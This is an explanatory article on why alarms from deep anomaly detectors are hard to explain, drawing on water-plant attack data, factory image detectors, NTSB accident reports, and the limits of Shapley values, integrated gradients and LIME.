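# Why explaining anomaly detectors remains unsolved in safety-critical settings

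## What does an anomaly detector compute, and what counts as explaining it?

Anomaly detection is the search for data that depart from a pattern of normal behaviour. An anomaly detector learns that pattern from past data, gives each new input a number called the anomaly score, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Banks run such detectors on card payments, carmakers on the camera images of self-driving cars, and industrial firms on the sensor readings of their plants. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) traces formal definitions of "discordant observations" back to the nineteenth century. Deep detectors, which use neural networks with many layers, are much more recent, and it is hard to say in terms a person can use why one of them did or did not raise an alarm. This matters most in safety-critical settings, where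 a missed or misread alarm can kill people or do great damage. Researchers were late to study the problem. *A Survey on Explainable Anomaly Detection* (Li, Zhu and van Leeuwen, 2023) found only a handful of earlier surveys on explanation, compared with many on detection, and concluded that the field had mostly pursued accuracy and left users to work out the reasons for themselves.

The Singapore University of Technology and Design has a small working water treatment plant for security research, the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT). In *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*, Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017) ran the plant for eleven days, seven undisturbed and four under attack, and logged 51 sensors, pumps and valves every second. In the fifth of the plant's six stages, pumps push water through a reverse-osmosis membrane, and a sensor named AIT504 measures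 how much salt is left in the water that comes through. During one attack, the team replaced the AIT504 reading with a false value of 16. In *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) trained a deep detector on the undisturbed days and ran it over this attack, and it raised an alarm more than 100 seconds after the false value began.

An operator, the person who receives the alarm and has to decide what to do, would want to know whether the alarm is real, where in the plant to look first, whether the water is bad or the reading is wrong, and whether to stop the process. The operator can't learn any of this from the alarm alone. Fung and colleagues also surveyed seven people who work with industrial control systems. Three complained of false alarms, which led to "wild goose chases", and two complained that alerts came with too little context to trace a cause.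 The sample is tiny, and everyone in it had experience with rule-based detectors, so deep networks did not create these complaints and are unlikely to resolve them.

### Normal data, scores and thresholds

Ruff and colleagues define an anomaly as an observation that deviates considerably from some concept of normality, and they formalise this with probability. If normal behaviour follows a distribution with density p⁺, an anomaly is any input x for which p⁺(x) ≤ τ, where τ is a small number, so that x lies in a region where normal data rarely fall. Nobody knows p⁺ for a water plant, so a detector estimates it or computes some other quantity, used as the anomaly score, that should be high where normal data are rare.

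Setting the threshold involves a trade-off between false alarms on normal inputs and missed anomalies, which are abnormal inputs that raise no alarm. A lower threshold catches more anomalies but produces more false alarms. Fung and colleagues set theirs so that 99.95 per cent of held-out normal readings fell below it. On a plant that logs once a second, about forty normal readings a day would still exceed that threshold, probably in clusters. Even with these false alarms, the type of network that raised the AIT504 alarm detected only 20 of the 43 manipulations in the SWaT data.

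The lack of an alarm over the other 23 also needs explaining. Since there is no single alarm to analyze, this requires something closer to what *Agentic AI for autonomous anomaly management in complex systems* describes as a global explanation, an account of how the detector decides in general.

Most detectors train only on data that is normal, or that their builders assume is normal. Anomalies are rare, experts who could label them are expensive, and engineers can seldom break a machine on purpose to collect examples. A bigger obstacle to training on anomalies is that past ones do not represent future ones. *A False Sense of Security?* (2022) tested machine-learning detectors for industrial plants, which can learn from recorded attacks as well as from normal operation, and found that they did not generalise well enough to catch new kinds of attack. A detector that has learned only what normal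 looks like can in principle react to a fault that nobody has imagined. But its training does not teach it which departures from normal matter. A harmless change of season and a dangerous leak may both be far from the training data, and if that data contains an unnoticed fault, the detector learns to treat the fault as normal.

### Three ways to compute the score

The detector in the AIT504 case works by prediction. From the last 50 seconds of readings it predicts the next value of every sensor, pump and valve, and compares the prediction with what arrives. A close relative, the autoencoder, rebuilds its input instead of predicting the next one. It has an encoder, which squeezes the input into a shorter code, and a decoder, which expands the code back to full size. The squeeze is essential, since a network free to copy its input would learn nothing about it. Training adjusts the network until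 normal inputs come back almost unchanged, in the hope that abnormal ones will come back badly. In both designs the score is the reconstruction error,

s(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²,

where x is the actual input and x̂ the model's version of it. In words: subtract the two, feature by feature, square the differences and add them up. (Fung and colleagues take the average instead of the sum, which changes only the scale.) The error comes already divided among the sensors, so it looks like an explanation, although the largest error need not sit on the faulty part.

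A second family measures distance to a learned centre. Its ancestor, Support Vector Data Description (SVDD), draws the smallest ball that holds most of the normal data. Deep SVDD first sends each input x through a neural network φ, which turns it into a point in a new space, and training moves the points for normal inputs as close as possible to a centre c. The score is the squared distance from that centre:

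s(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖².

George (2025), in *Explainable Deep Convolutional Multi-Type Anomaly Detection*, credits the deep version with better performance on complex data for which useful features are hard to obtain. However, a network that sent every input to c would achieve a perfect training result while giving every input a score of zero, so designers have to add constraints to prevent this. The scores are also hard to explain because the axes of the new space have no names. A score of 3 is a distance, but not in a unit an engineer would recognise, and attributing parts of it to particular sensors requires a further method.

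Nearest-neighbour detectors skip the model of normality and keep the normal examples themselves. To score a new input, the detector finds the k stored examples closest to it and takes, in one common version, the average distance:

s(x) = (1/k) · (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ),

where d₁ to dₖ are the distances to those k examples. If the distances are between raw sensor readings, an operator can pull up the closest normal record and compare it with the present one, which is already a decent explanation. Many image detectors, however, measure distance between features that a pre-trained network has extracted, and there "close" means close in the network's features, which may not match what a person would call similar.

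These formulas in effect define an anomaly differently, and their results differ in practice. Ruff and colleagues compared nine detectors on photographs of factory products, using a scale on which 50 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. On carpet, a one-class detector of the Deep SVDD type scored 90.6 and an autoencoder scored 36.8. On wood, the two scored nearly the same, at 91.6 and 88.5, and an older statistical method with no neural network scored higher than both.

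### What makes a deep detector opaque

When a single thermometer triggers an alarm, the explanation is that the temperature passed the limit. The SWaT detector takes in 50 seconds of readings from dozens of components, around 2,500 numbers, and reduces its errors to a single score. Each layer of the network mixes the outputs of the layer before it non-linearly, so the effect of one reading on the score depends on all the others. The network learns its intermediate quantities in training, so no one chose or named them, and without labelled anomalies to learn from, no one steered them towards the distinctions an engineer would draw. As a result, deep detectors "give no native explanation" (*Witnesses Explain Anomalies*, 2026).

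A detector can get perfect test results while relying on the wrong features. Ruff and colleagues took images of handwritten digits, spoiled some of them with vertical stripes, and found three detectors that separated spoiled from clean perfectly. They then computed which pixels had driven the anomaly scores. A kernel density estimator, the statistical method that had done well on wood, responded to the stripes and to some of the digit. The deep one-class detector responded strongly to vertical edges. The autoencoder responded to the stripes, but also to the corners of the image, where nothing was wrong. These detectors could behave quite differently on the next batch of defects, and a buyer could not have learned this from their identical test results. Researchers call it the Clever Hans effect when a model gives right answers for wrong reasons, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic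 but was reading its questioner's body language. The pixel maps call for some caution, because the method that produced them works on neural networks. The team first had to rewrite each detector as an equivalent network, and they note that the maps depend on how this is done.

### Three things that people call an explanation

Someone who asks why an alarm went off may want to know which parts of the input made the model's score high, what is abnormal about the input compared with normal ones, or which event started the anomaly (its root cause, as opposed to its later effects). These are questions about the model, the data and the world, respectively. Li and colleagues separate the model question from the data question. If an expert spots an anomaly by eye, or if the detector is confidential, only the data question can be answered. Their survey treats root causes as something that explanations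 might help users find. Yet their definition of the field covers knowledge "either contained in data or learned by the model", so two methods can both count as explaining an anomaly while answering different questions.

The paper's example is credit card fraud. The bank wants to catch people who obtain money or goods by unethical means, but the detector flags unusually large payments and payments from new places. An explanation method might then report that a payment stood out because it happened at midnight. All three descriptions can be true of one payment. But a clerk who treats the midnight timing as a reason to suspect fraud makes two errors, because the explanation may not reflect what the detector flagged, and an unusual payment may not be fraudulent.

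The water plant shows the same split, with more at stake. When the salt reading from sensor AIT504 jumped to 16, the model's prediction error for that sensor was too small to trigger the detector. The total error crossed the threshold only after the plant's controllers reacted to the false value and other readings drifted away from the model's predictions. An accurate explanation of the high score would therefore spread responsibility over many components, most of them working properly. The data show a simpler sequence, in which the salt reading rose to 16 and the rest of the plant followed. The root cause was that Goh and colleagues had intercepted messages on the plant's network and altered them before they reached the controllers. A torn membrane that let real salt through could have produced the same reading, and studying that reading alone would not distinguish the two causes.

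An anomaly can also outlast its cause. In another SWaT attack, a false reading of a tank's water level lasted 12 minutes, but the real readings took nearly two hours to settle. An operator who responded to an alarm in the second hour would have found a real abnormality whose cause had already ended.

Most methods for explaining deep detectors address the model question. They produce post hoc explanations, which are computed after the fact for a model that was not built to be interpretable. A shallow decision tree or a short list of rules doesn't need a post hoc explanation, because a person can read the reason for an output directly from the model. The most common post hoc explanation is an attribution, which gives each input feature (such as a sensor or a pixel) a share of the responsibility for the output. The sample alarm screen that Fung and colleagues showed to their seven respondents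 resembles an attribution. It ranks ten components, headed by a pressure gauge with a score of 10.11, a valve with 8.74 and a pump with 2.03, each marked HIGH. An operator cannot tell from this list whether the valve is broken, has responded correctly to trouble elsewhere, or is reporting a false position.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model computed, not how convincing it looks. Li and colleagues use "fidelity" more broadly, for the agreement between what users want to catch, what the detector catches and what the explanation describes. The narrow sense is worth keeping separate because in the AIT504 case a faithful explanation may well be unhelpful. If the score came mostly from the drifting components, a faithful attribution would point to them, and the operator would inspect healthy equipment. An attribution to AIT504 would direct the operator to the right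 place but might misdescribe the model. It might also be partly faithful, because the false reading was an input to the predictions for every other component and so may have contributed to their errors, even though AIT504's own error was small.

### Why alarms are harder to explain than classifications

A classifier that sorts photographs into cats and dogs is trained on many examples of both, so we can explain its answer by pointing to evidence for the class, such as whiskers or slit pupils. An anomaly detector has no second class whose features could serve as evidence. Ruff and colleagues write that "anything not normal is by definition an anomaly", so an explanation has to show how the input differs from what is normal.

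Many attribution methods explain an input by comparing it with a "normal" reference input, which somebody has to choose. For the methods that required one, Fung and colleagues mostly used the average value of each component during normal operation. But the average for a valve that is either open or shut is a position in between that the valve never takes, and a plant with every component at its average may be in a state that no working plant has ever been in. Fung and colleagues suggest that reference-based methods did poorly in their tests partly because no single input represents normal plant behaviour well. Using the most similar normal record as the reference avoids impossible states but requires a definition of similarity.

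Some anomalies consist of something that fails to happen. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) describes an attack on LIT101, the water-level sensor in SWaT's first tank, in which the controller receives a constant value while the tank drains. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) reports a recorded case, with LIT101 stuck at 700 mm while a pump emptied the tank for 20 minutes. A stuck reading can lie well inside the normal range (the mildest manipulation in the SWaT data was 0.06 standard deviations from the sensor's usual mean). It is anomalous because the level should be falling. An attribution can assign much of the anomaly to LIT101, but it can't express that the reading should have changed. The counterpart in images is a missing part, where there may be no abnormal object to highlight.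 *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (2026) handles such cases by reporting how many objects of a kind the image contains and how many a normal one would, which is closer to what an inspector needs.

Several explanations can also fit the same anomaly. Suppose the flow meter shows water entering the tank, the outlet pump is off, and the level stays flat. The record would be normal if the flow were zero or if the level were rising. The flow meter may be wrong, the level sensor may be wrong, or the tank may have a leak. A classification can also rest on several pieces of evidence, but those usually support the same label, whereas these explanations compete and each calls for a different repair. Sometimes more than one is true. The 32 SWaT attacks that Fung and colleagues studied contain 43 separate manipulations, so for some of them an explanation that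 named a single cause would have been incomplete even if it was right.

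## What can go wrong when nobody knows why a detector fires?

The experiment with striped digits used artificially spoiled images, and its detectors earned perfect test scores while reacting partly to the wrong features. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found a similar flaw in detectors for factory products and measured how many defects it would make them miss. They worked with MVTec AD, a widely used set of photographs of 15 kinds of product and material, including bottles, screws, carpet and wood. For each kind, the training images show only sound items, while the test images show both sound and defective ones.

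### Better images, more missed defects

The detector examined most closely is a nearest-neighbour detector with no neural network. It takes photographs shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels and scores each one by its squared pixel distance to stored images of defect-free items, averaged so that the closest matches count most. On five kinds of product (bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood), it did surprisingly well, with an average F1 score of 0.92 out of 1. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of defects caught. The detector missed 4 per cent of the defective items.

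The team then traced the anomaly scores back to the pixels. Most of each score came from the defect itself, as it should, but a noticeable part came from the background. To find out why, they split the scores by frequency, meaning how quickly brightness and colour change from one pixel to the next. Grain and speckle are high-frequency, while a smooth bottle wall is low-frequency. The background's contribution was mostly high-frequency, so the detector was also reacting to fine grain that has nothing to do with whether a bottle is cracked.

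An invented example shows how grain can matter so much. An image of this size holds about 150,000 colour values, which the detector scales to lie between −1 and 1. A scratch that changes 500 of them by 0.5 each adds 500 × 0.5², or 125, to the squared distance. Grain that shifts every value by just 0.03, which nobody would notice, adds 150,000 × 0.03², or 135. A sound item would then score about 135 and a scratched one about 260, so an engineer might sensibly set the threshold at 200.

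Kauffmann and colleagues next changed how they shrank the photographs. The original method, nearest-neighbour resizing, copies one pixel from each small block of the large photograph and discards the rest, so any grain in that pixel carries over to the small image. The replacement blends neighbouring pixels (a step known as antialiasing), which cancels out much of the grain. The new images were better by any normal standard, but the detector's F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of defects it missed rose from 4 to 26 per cent.

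The misses rose because the smoother images lowered every score while the threshold stayed the same. In the invented example, if smoothing halves the grain's contribution, the scratched item scores about 193 and passes as normal. The scratch is as visible as before, but the item had exceeded the threshold only because the grain added to its score.

By the same reasoning, a detector's performance should drop more if its formula gives small differences more weight. Kauffmann and colleagues tested this by changing the exponent. When they added up plain differences instead of squared ones, the F1 score fell further, from 0.93 to 0.74. With fourth powers, which shrink small differences to almost nothing, it fell from 0.91 to 0.83. That is still a large drop, so changing the exponent alone does not solve the problem.

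PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector, had a milder form of the same weakness. It runs each image through a pre-trained neural network, compares the features of small patches with those of stored patches from defect-free items, and scores the image by its most unusual patch. Its F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.85, although this method should make it much less sensitive to grain spread thinly across an image.

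In a real factory, the change could come from a routine software update. Nothing would crash, and since all the scores would drop, alarms would become rarer. A manager could easily mistake that for an improvement in production. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, from the researchers' institute, BIFOLD, notes that noisier images can also make a detector malfunction. In that case, though, people would at least notice the burst of false alarms.

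### Why the test scores looked fine

An ordinary test checks the detector on images held back from training. These come from the same cameras and are resized the same way as the training images, so they have the same grain. As long as the grain adds about the same amount to every score, an engineer can set a threshold that allows for it without knowing it is there. The test score of 0.92 accurately measured how the detector performed on images with that much grain, but not on any others.

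Collecting more normal images would not have helped much. Kauffmann and colleagues trace the flaw more to the design of the detectors than to the data. A classifier trained on labelled defects can learn to filter out grain, but a detector trained only on defect-free items has no such examples to learn from. The pixel-distance detector could not use them anyway, because its formula counts every pixel equally.

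Detectors that borrow a pre-trained network can also inherit its mistakes. The same study found that PubMedCLIP, a network trained on medical images and their captions, rated pairs of COVID-19 chest X-rays as similar largely because both had text printed on them. A classifier built on this network reached 88.6 per cent accuracy, averaged over patients with and without the disease. It classified every image from one of the test set's two collections correctly, but in the other, more varied collection it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40 per cent of the patients who did not have it. This model was a classifier, but an anomaly detector that measured distances between PubMedCLIP's features would rely on the same faulty measure of similarity.

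### Would a better test have been enough?

Explanation exposed the detector's reliance on grain, but testing could have found it too. The team measured the fall from 0.92 to 0.80 by resizing the images differently and counting the mistakes, which an engineer could have done without ever seeing a map of pixel contributions. Tests with blurred, noisy or badly lit images are easy to run, work on any detector, and give a miss rate, which no explanation does.

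It is hard to know which conditions to change. A factory might replace a lamp, a lens, a camera or a compression setting, but few people would see the resizing algorithm as a risk, especially when the new one is better. The frequency analysis gave the team a specific reason to try changing it and also suggested a fix. When they put a blur in front of the pixel-distance detector, its F1 score was 0.94 on the original images and 0.93 on the smoother ones. With the same blur, PatchCore scored 0.97 and 0.96. Both detectors did better than they had without the blur, even on the original images, which suggests that the grain had never been useful evidence.

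Finding the fault required the right kind of explanation. The pixel maps showed most of the score sitting on the defect, and an inspector who saw only those maps might have approved the detector. A factory limited to one safeguard would probably do better to test the detector under changed conditions, and to repeat the test whenever anything between the camera and the detector changes. Explanation is most useful for deciding what that test should include.

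### The arithmetic of false alarms

A detector that works as designed can also fail its users because so many normal readings exceed its threshold. At the water treatment plant, 0.05 per cent of normal readings would do so, which is about 43 a day, or 302 for each real event if the plant has one a week. The network in that study missed 23 of 43 manipulations. If the detector misses events at the same rate, about 650 normal readings would exceed the threshold for each event it catches.

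Operators see fewer than 302 separate alarms, because neighbouring readings are alike. A fluctuation in the flow may hold the score above the threshold for several seconds, which an operator would experience as one alarm. The plant has about 30 false alarms a week if the false readings come in runs of ten, and five if each run lasts a minute.

Merging readings into alarms also changes how accurate the detector appears. Suppose the weekly event lasts ten minutes and half of its 600 readings pass the threshold. Then about 300 of the 602 readings over the threshold come from the event, and a vendor could truthfully say that half of them are correct. But if those 300 readings merge into a single alarm, while the 302 false ones are scattered through the week in 30 short runs, the operator gets 31 alarms, of which one is real.

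If an operator needs 20 minutes to check an alarm that comes without a reason, false alarms take up ten hours a week. An operator who dismissed every alarm would be right 30 times out of 31. An explanation could help if it let the operator reject most false alarms in seconds without also rejecting the real one. The obvious alternative is to raise the threshold. If only 0.005 per cent of normal readings exceeded it, about 30 readings a week would still do so, and the detector would miss more real events. All of these figures assume that next month's normal data look like the data used to set the threshold, and the resizing experiment shows how easily that assumption fails.

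Air traffic control has a related problem. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, analyses the control tower's conflict alert. Three algorithms separately check for aircraft on converging straight paths, conflicts created by manoeuvres, and aircraft that are already too close. Whichever one fires, the controller gets the same sound and flashing letters, and has to work out from other information how serious the conflict is.

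Controllers at the airport told investigators that they often heard the alert for aircraft that were not in conflict, such as those on diverging paths. The NTSB cites an estimate that 81 to 87 per cent of such alerts are nuisance alerts, and warns that rates this high may desensitise controllers. It also cites Allendoerfer and colleagues (2007), who analysed 607 alerts from 22 facilities. Controllers did not respond to 44 per cent of alerts around airports. When they did act, they had already done so before the alert in 67 per cent of cases.

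Investigators concluded that an alert with no sign of severity adds to a controller's mental load, and the NTSB recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration base the alerts on the severity of the conflict. None of this shows that a better alert would have prevented the collision. The controller responded about six seconds after the alert began, once he had finished an exchange with another helicopter, so he did not ignore it. The system also runs on fixed rules that were not learned from data.

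### A leak alarm that pointed to the wrong place

The link between a bad explanation and the damage is much clearer in an earlier accident. On the afternoon of 1 October 2021, a leak alarm sounded on an oil platform off Huntington Beach, California. A 17-mile pipeline, mostly on the seabed, carried crude oil from the platform to the shore. Ships' anchors had struck it months earlier, and it had now cracked nearly five miles from the coast. The NTSB's *Anchor Strike of Underwater Pipeline and Eventual Crude Oil Release* (2024) describes how the controllers received eight leak alarms over about 14 hours and kept restarting the pumps. About 34 barrels of oil escaped in the five minutes after the first alarm. The total reached an estimated 588 barrels, and the damage came to about $160 million.

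The leak detector compared the oil entering the pipeline with the oil leaving it, and estimated the position of a leak from pressure readings at the two ends. It reported a leak at "Mile 0", which is the platform itself, so the controllers sent someone to check the pumps, the meters and the pipe down to the waterline. He found no oil each time. This was a reasonable way to test the detector's explanation, but the explanation was wrong, so each check made the controllers more confident that the alarm was false. The NTSB lists the incorrect location among the causes of their mistake.

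They also had other explanations. Equipment trouble earlier that day had sent up to 100 times the usual amount of water into the pipeline, and the controllers blamed the water for many of the strange readings. The link between the platform and the shore also kept dropping out, and each dropout set off a separate alarm, with six in one two-hour period. The day controller told investigators that he took the first leak alarm for another lost connection, because "it happens to us all the time". The NTSB later found no correlation between lost connections and leak alarms in the alarm records. The controllers could not easily have known this during the shift, and the alarm did not help them tell a leak from a lost connection.

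Still, a better explanation might not have been enough. The company's procedure, printed in bold red letters, told controllers to shut the pipeline down if the system indicated a leak, whatever they believed about the cause. They also had more information than the mile marker. Their screens showed warning values that rose while the pump was running, and the system plotted the growing gap between oil sent and oil received. They measured the flow by hand and found 16 to 20 barrels an hour missing. They then had a boat search for oil in the dark, and when its crew found nothing, they restarted the pump. Neither controller had been formally trained on the leak detector, and the NTSB concluded that poor training caused the incorrect response.

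The accident shows that operators will act on an explanation even when it is wrong, and that a false location can be worse than none. If the console had shown only that oil was missing somewhere along 17 miles of pipe, the clean water around the platform would have been much weaker evidence of a false alarm. The accident is not evidence about neural networks, because this detector was a volume calculation that an engineer could follow line by line.

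Controllers can hesitate in the same way when there is no alarm. In November 2023, a pipeline southeast of Venice, Louisiana, released about 1.1 million gallons of crude oil. According to the NTSB's *Third Coast Infrastructure LLC Crude Oil Release*, the monitoring data indicated a leak for more than 11 hours without triggering an alert, and the controller, unsure whether the data were accurate, did not shut the system down. The company has since added a leak alarm with a tolerance based on historical flow patterns. Its controllers should no longer have to spot leaks unaided, but they will have to judge whether an unusual flow is a leak or just missing from the historical data.

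## Can Shapley values and gradients say which input caused an alarm?

The leak alarm off Huntington Beach came with a location, and the controllers acted on it. Deep detectors don't provide one, and the nearest substitute is an attribution of the alarm to particular inputs. Researchers designed the best-known attribution methods (integrated gradients, Shapley values and LIME) to explain why a model made a prediction. But an alarm often means that the prediction did not match what happened, and that mismatch is much harder to divide among the inputs.

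### How the methods divide an output

Suppose two valves feed one pipe, and a model predicts the flow as f = 2a + b, where a and b are how far each valve is open. When a is 1 and b is 3, the predicted flow is 5, and we want to know how much of it comes from each valve.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The method starts at a reference point, here with both valves shut, and moves in a straight line to the actual input. At each step it measures the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as one input changes. It then averages the gradients and multiplies by the distance that the input has moved:

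IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where x is the input, x′ is the reference point, and α runs from 0 at the reference point to 1 at the input. In the example the gradients are 2 and 1 all along the line, so valve a gets 2 × 1 = 2 and valve b gets 1 × 3 = 3. These add up to 5, the difference between the outputs at the two ends of the line. Researchers call this property completeness, and it makes the attributions look like a proper set of accounts.

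Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its players. Here the players are the inputs. Start with none of them, add them one at a time, and note how much the output changes when each one joins. The order can matter, so the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders. For the two valves the answer is again 2 and 3. If the flow were a × b instead, with settings of 2 and 3, the first valve to join would add nothing and the second would add all 6, so each would get 3. For n inputs the formula is

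φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present.

The 51 components of the SWaT water plant form more than two quadrillion such sets, so programs like kernel SHAP estimate Shapley values from a sample of them. Most models also cannot run with inputs missing. Somebody has to fill the gaps, either with fixed reference values or with values from other records, and the result depends on the choice.

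LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes perhaps a thousand slightly altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, fits a weighted sum to the results and reports the weights. For the two valves, the weights would be about 2 and 1, because LIME measures how sensitive the prediction is to each valve rather than how much each one contributed.

### Why the gap drops out

The detector compares the prediction with a flow meter. If the meter reads 5, nothing is wrong. If it reads 9, the gap is 4 and the detector raises an alarm. Integrated gradients give the valves 2 and 3 in both cases, because the calculation doesn't use the meter reading.

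The attributions stay the same if an engineer explains the gap f − y, where y is the meter reading, instead of the prediction f. *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (Idé and Abe, 2023) proves this for integrated gradients, Shapley values and LIME. With integrated gradients, y stays fixed while the valve settings vary, so subtracting it doesn't change the gradients. With Shapley values, y appears in both v(S ∪ {i}) and v(S) and cancels. LIME absorbs y into the constant term of the weighted sum. The paper calls these methods "deviation-agnostic" because their attributions don't depend on the gap between prediction and observation. The valves would still get 2 and 3 if the meter read 1, which would mean the flow was too low instead of too high.

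They also tested this on a wavy function, using two points with the same inputs and the same prediction of 0, but observed values of 1 and −1. Integrated gradients, Shapley values and LIME each gave the two points exactly the same attributions.

The methods may still identify useful inputs, since an input that strongly affects the prediction is often a good place to look for an error. Idé and Abe took the five worst outliers in each of three datasets, two on house prices and one on diabetes, and compared the blind methods with their own, which responds to the gap. On average, 60 to 100 per cent of the inputs ranked in the top quarter were the same. The signs agreed less well. On the Californian house prices, LIME and integrated gradients gave the opposite sign for about half the inputs. An operator might therefore check the right valve but be wrong about whether it was too far open or too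 far shut. The comparison does not show which method was right, because it used Idé and Abe's own proposed method as the standard.

### Explaining the error instead

Most detectors square the gap to get their score. The theorem does not cover this squared error, (f − y)², whose gradients depend on the meter reading, so the obvious reply to Idé and Abe is to explain the squared error instead.

With the meter at 9, the squared error is 81 at the reference point, where both valves are shut and the prediction is 0. At the actual input it is 16. Along the line between them, the gap between the meter reading and the prediction shrinks evenly from 9 to 4 and averages 6.5, so integrated gradients give valve a −2 × 6.5 × 2 × 1 = −26 and valve b −2 × 6.5 × 1 × 3 = −39. Both numbers are negative, so the valve settings made the error smaller. Because the reference point is more anomalous than the input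 that caused the alarm, this correctly explains why the score is lower than it would be with both valves shut and the meter at 9, but the operator wanted to know why the score is high.

A sensible reference point would have an error of zero. Many do, and each leads to a different explanation of the same alarm:

| Reference point (a, b) | Squared error there | Attribution to a | Attribution to b |
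|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 81 | −26 | −39 |
| (3, 3) | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| (1, 7) | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| (2.6, 3.8) | 0 | 12.8 | 3.2 |

Whoever chooses between (3, 3) and (1, 7) has in effect decided which valve to blame before running the method.

Autoencoders complicate this further, because every reading is both an input and a value to be rebuilt. We can imitate that by treating the meter reading as a third input. Suppose the reference point has both valves shut and the meter at 0, where the error is zero. Integrated gradients then assign −8 and −12 to the valves and 36 to the meter, which suggests that the meter caused the alarm. But a reference point with both valves at 3 and the meter at 9 is just as normal, and from there they assign the entire error of 16 to valve a.

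### Which normal record to compare with

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the mathematics, notes that every additive attribution method needs a reference point, even if its designers don't state one. Choosing one is fairly easy for a classifier. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a reference point where the output is near zero, such as a black image, which contains no evidence for any class. The choice is harder for an anomaly detector because an all-zero input is itself abnormal, whether it is a black image in place of a photograph of a bottle or a plant's sensors all reading zero.

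The average record is no safer as a reference point, since the plant may never be in that state. An input can also seem important only because its value is far from the reference point. In the valve example, the flow is twice as sensitive to a as to b, but b got a larger share of the prediction because its value of 3 is further from 0 than a's value of 1. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) found the same effect in the Lorenz-63 system, a small set of chaotic equations, and concluded that nobody can interpret an attribution map without knowing its reference point.

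Takeishi and Kawahara measured how much the choice of reference records matters in *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values* (2020). They altered one value in a normal record and checked how high each method ranked it. Their score is 1 if the altered value always comes first, 0.5 if it always comes second, and so on. They ran kernel SHAP with two sets of reference records: eight cluster centres that summarised the training data, and the eight training records most similar to the input. With a statistical detector on the Musk dataset, using the similar records instead of the cluster centres raised the score from 0.25 to 0.84. With the same type of detector on the Lympho dataset, it lowered the score from 0.78 to 0.09, so neither set worked well on both datasets.

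A common response is to average over many reference points. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews several versions, including Expected Gradients, which averages integrated gradients over records drawn from the data. *Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (2026) instead averages over random draws from a noise distribution. Averaging removes the need to justify a single record, but somebody still has to choose the population, and the attributions can cancel out. The valves get 2 and 3 from a reference point of (0, 0) and −2 and −3 from (2, 6), so the average for each is zero. An input in the middle of the normal range therefore gets no explanation, however wrong the prediction was.

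Idé and Abe saw this in Boston house-price data. For one outlier, integrated gradients measured from the average record gave the number of rooms a large attribution. That attribution disappeared when they averaged over many reference records. When they repeated the averaging with ten random samples of 100 records, the attribution to rooms varied by more than its own size.

*Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) instead picks reference records that resemble the anomaly. This keeps a winter night from being compared with a summer afternoon. The risk is that the chosen records partly resemble the fault too. If a temperature sensor is stuck at 30 degrees, a search for similar records will return mostly hot days, and the temperature may then look normal.

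### Correcting the input

*Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation* (Idé, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that finds a small correction to the inputs that would have made the observation likely. The size of each input's correction is its attribution. The paper describes this as measuring the deviation horizontally, along the inputs, instead of vertically, between prediction and observation.

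In the valve example, the corrections have to add 4 to the predicted flow. Opening valve a by 2 or valve b by 4 would be enough. The correction with the smallest sum of squares is 1.6 for a and 0.8 for b, since 2 × 1.6 + 0.8 = 4. An operator could read this as "the flow of 9 would be normal if the valves were at 2.6 and 3.8". If the meter read 1, the corrections would be −1.6 and −0.8, so unlike the earlier methods, this one distinguishes too much flow from too little. The corrected input also serves as the reference point, so nobody has to choose one by hand.

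The full method doesn't insist on closing the gap. It minimises

(1/N) Σₜ [yₜ − f(xₜ + δ)]² / (2σₜ²) + (λ/2)‖δ‖² + ν‖δ‖₁,

where δ is the list of corrections and N is the number of records that share it (24 if an engineer wants one explanation for a day of hourly readings). The first term is the remaining gap, scaled by σₜ, the typical size of the model's errors on similar inputs. The second penalises large corrections, and the third pushes small ones to exactly zero, so that the list stays short. The weights λ and ν set how strong the penalties are.

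The corrections depend on these settings. With σ = 1, λ = 0.5 and ν = 0.1, the corrections in the valve example shrink to about 1.47 and 0.64, which closes 3.6 of the gap of 4. If the model is routinely wrong by about 4, so that σ = 4, they shrink to 0.51 and 0.15, which is reasonable because a gap of 4 is then ordinary. The units also matter, because a valve position in per cent would need a correction a hundred times larger than the same position as a fraction. Idé and Abe therefore recommend rescaling the inputs first. They also leave ν for engineers to tune by hand.

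The method separates unusual inputs from inputs that matter. In the Californian data, the worst outlier was a district with unusually large households and unusually low incomes. Household size hardly affected the predicted house price, and its correction was almost zero. Income had the largest correction, which was positive, meaning that incomes were too low for houses that expensive.

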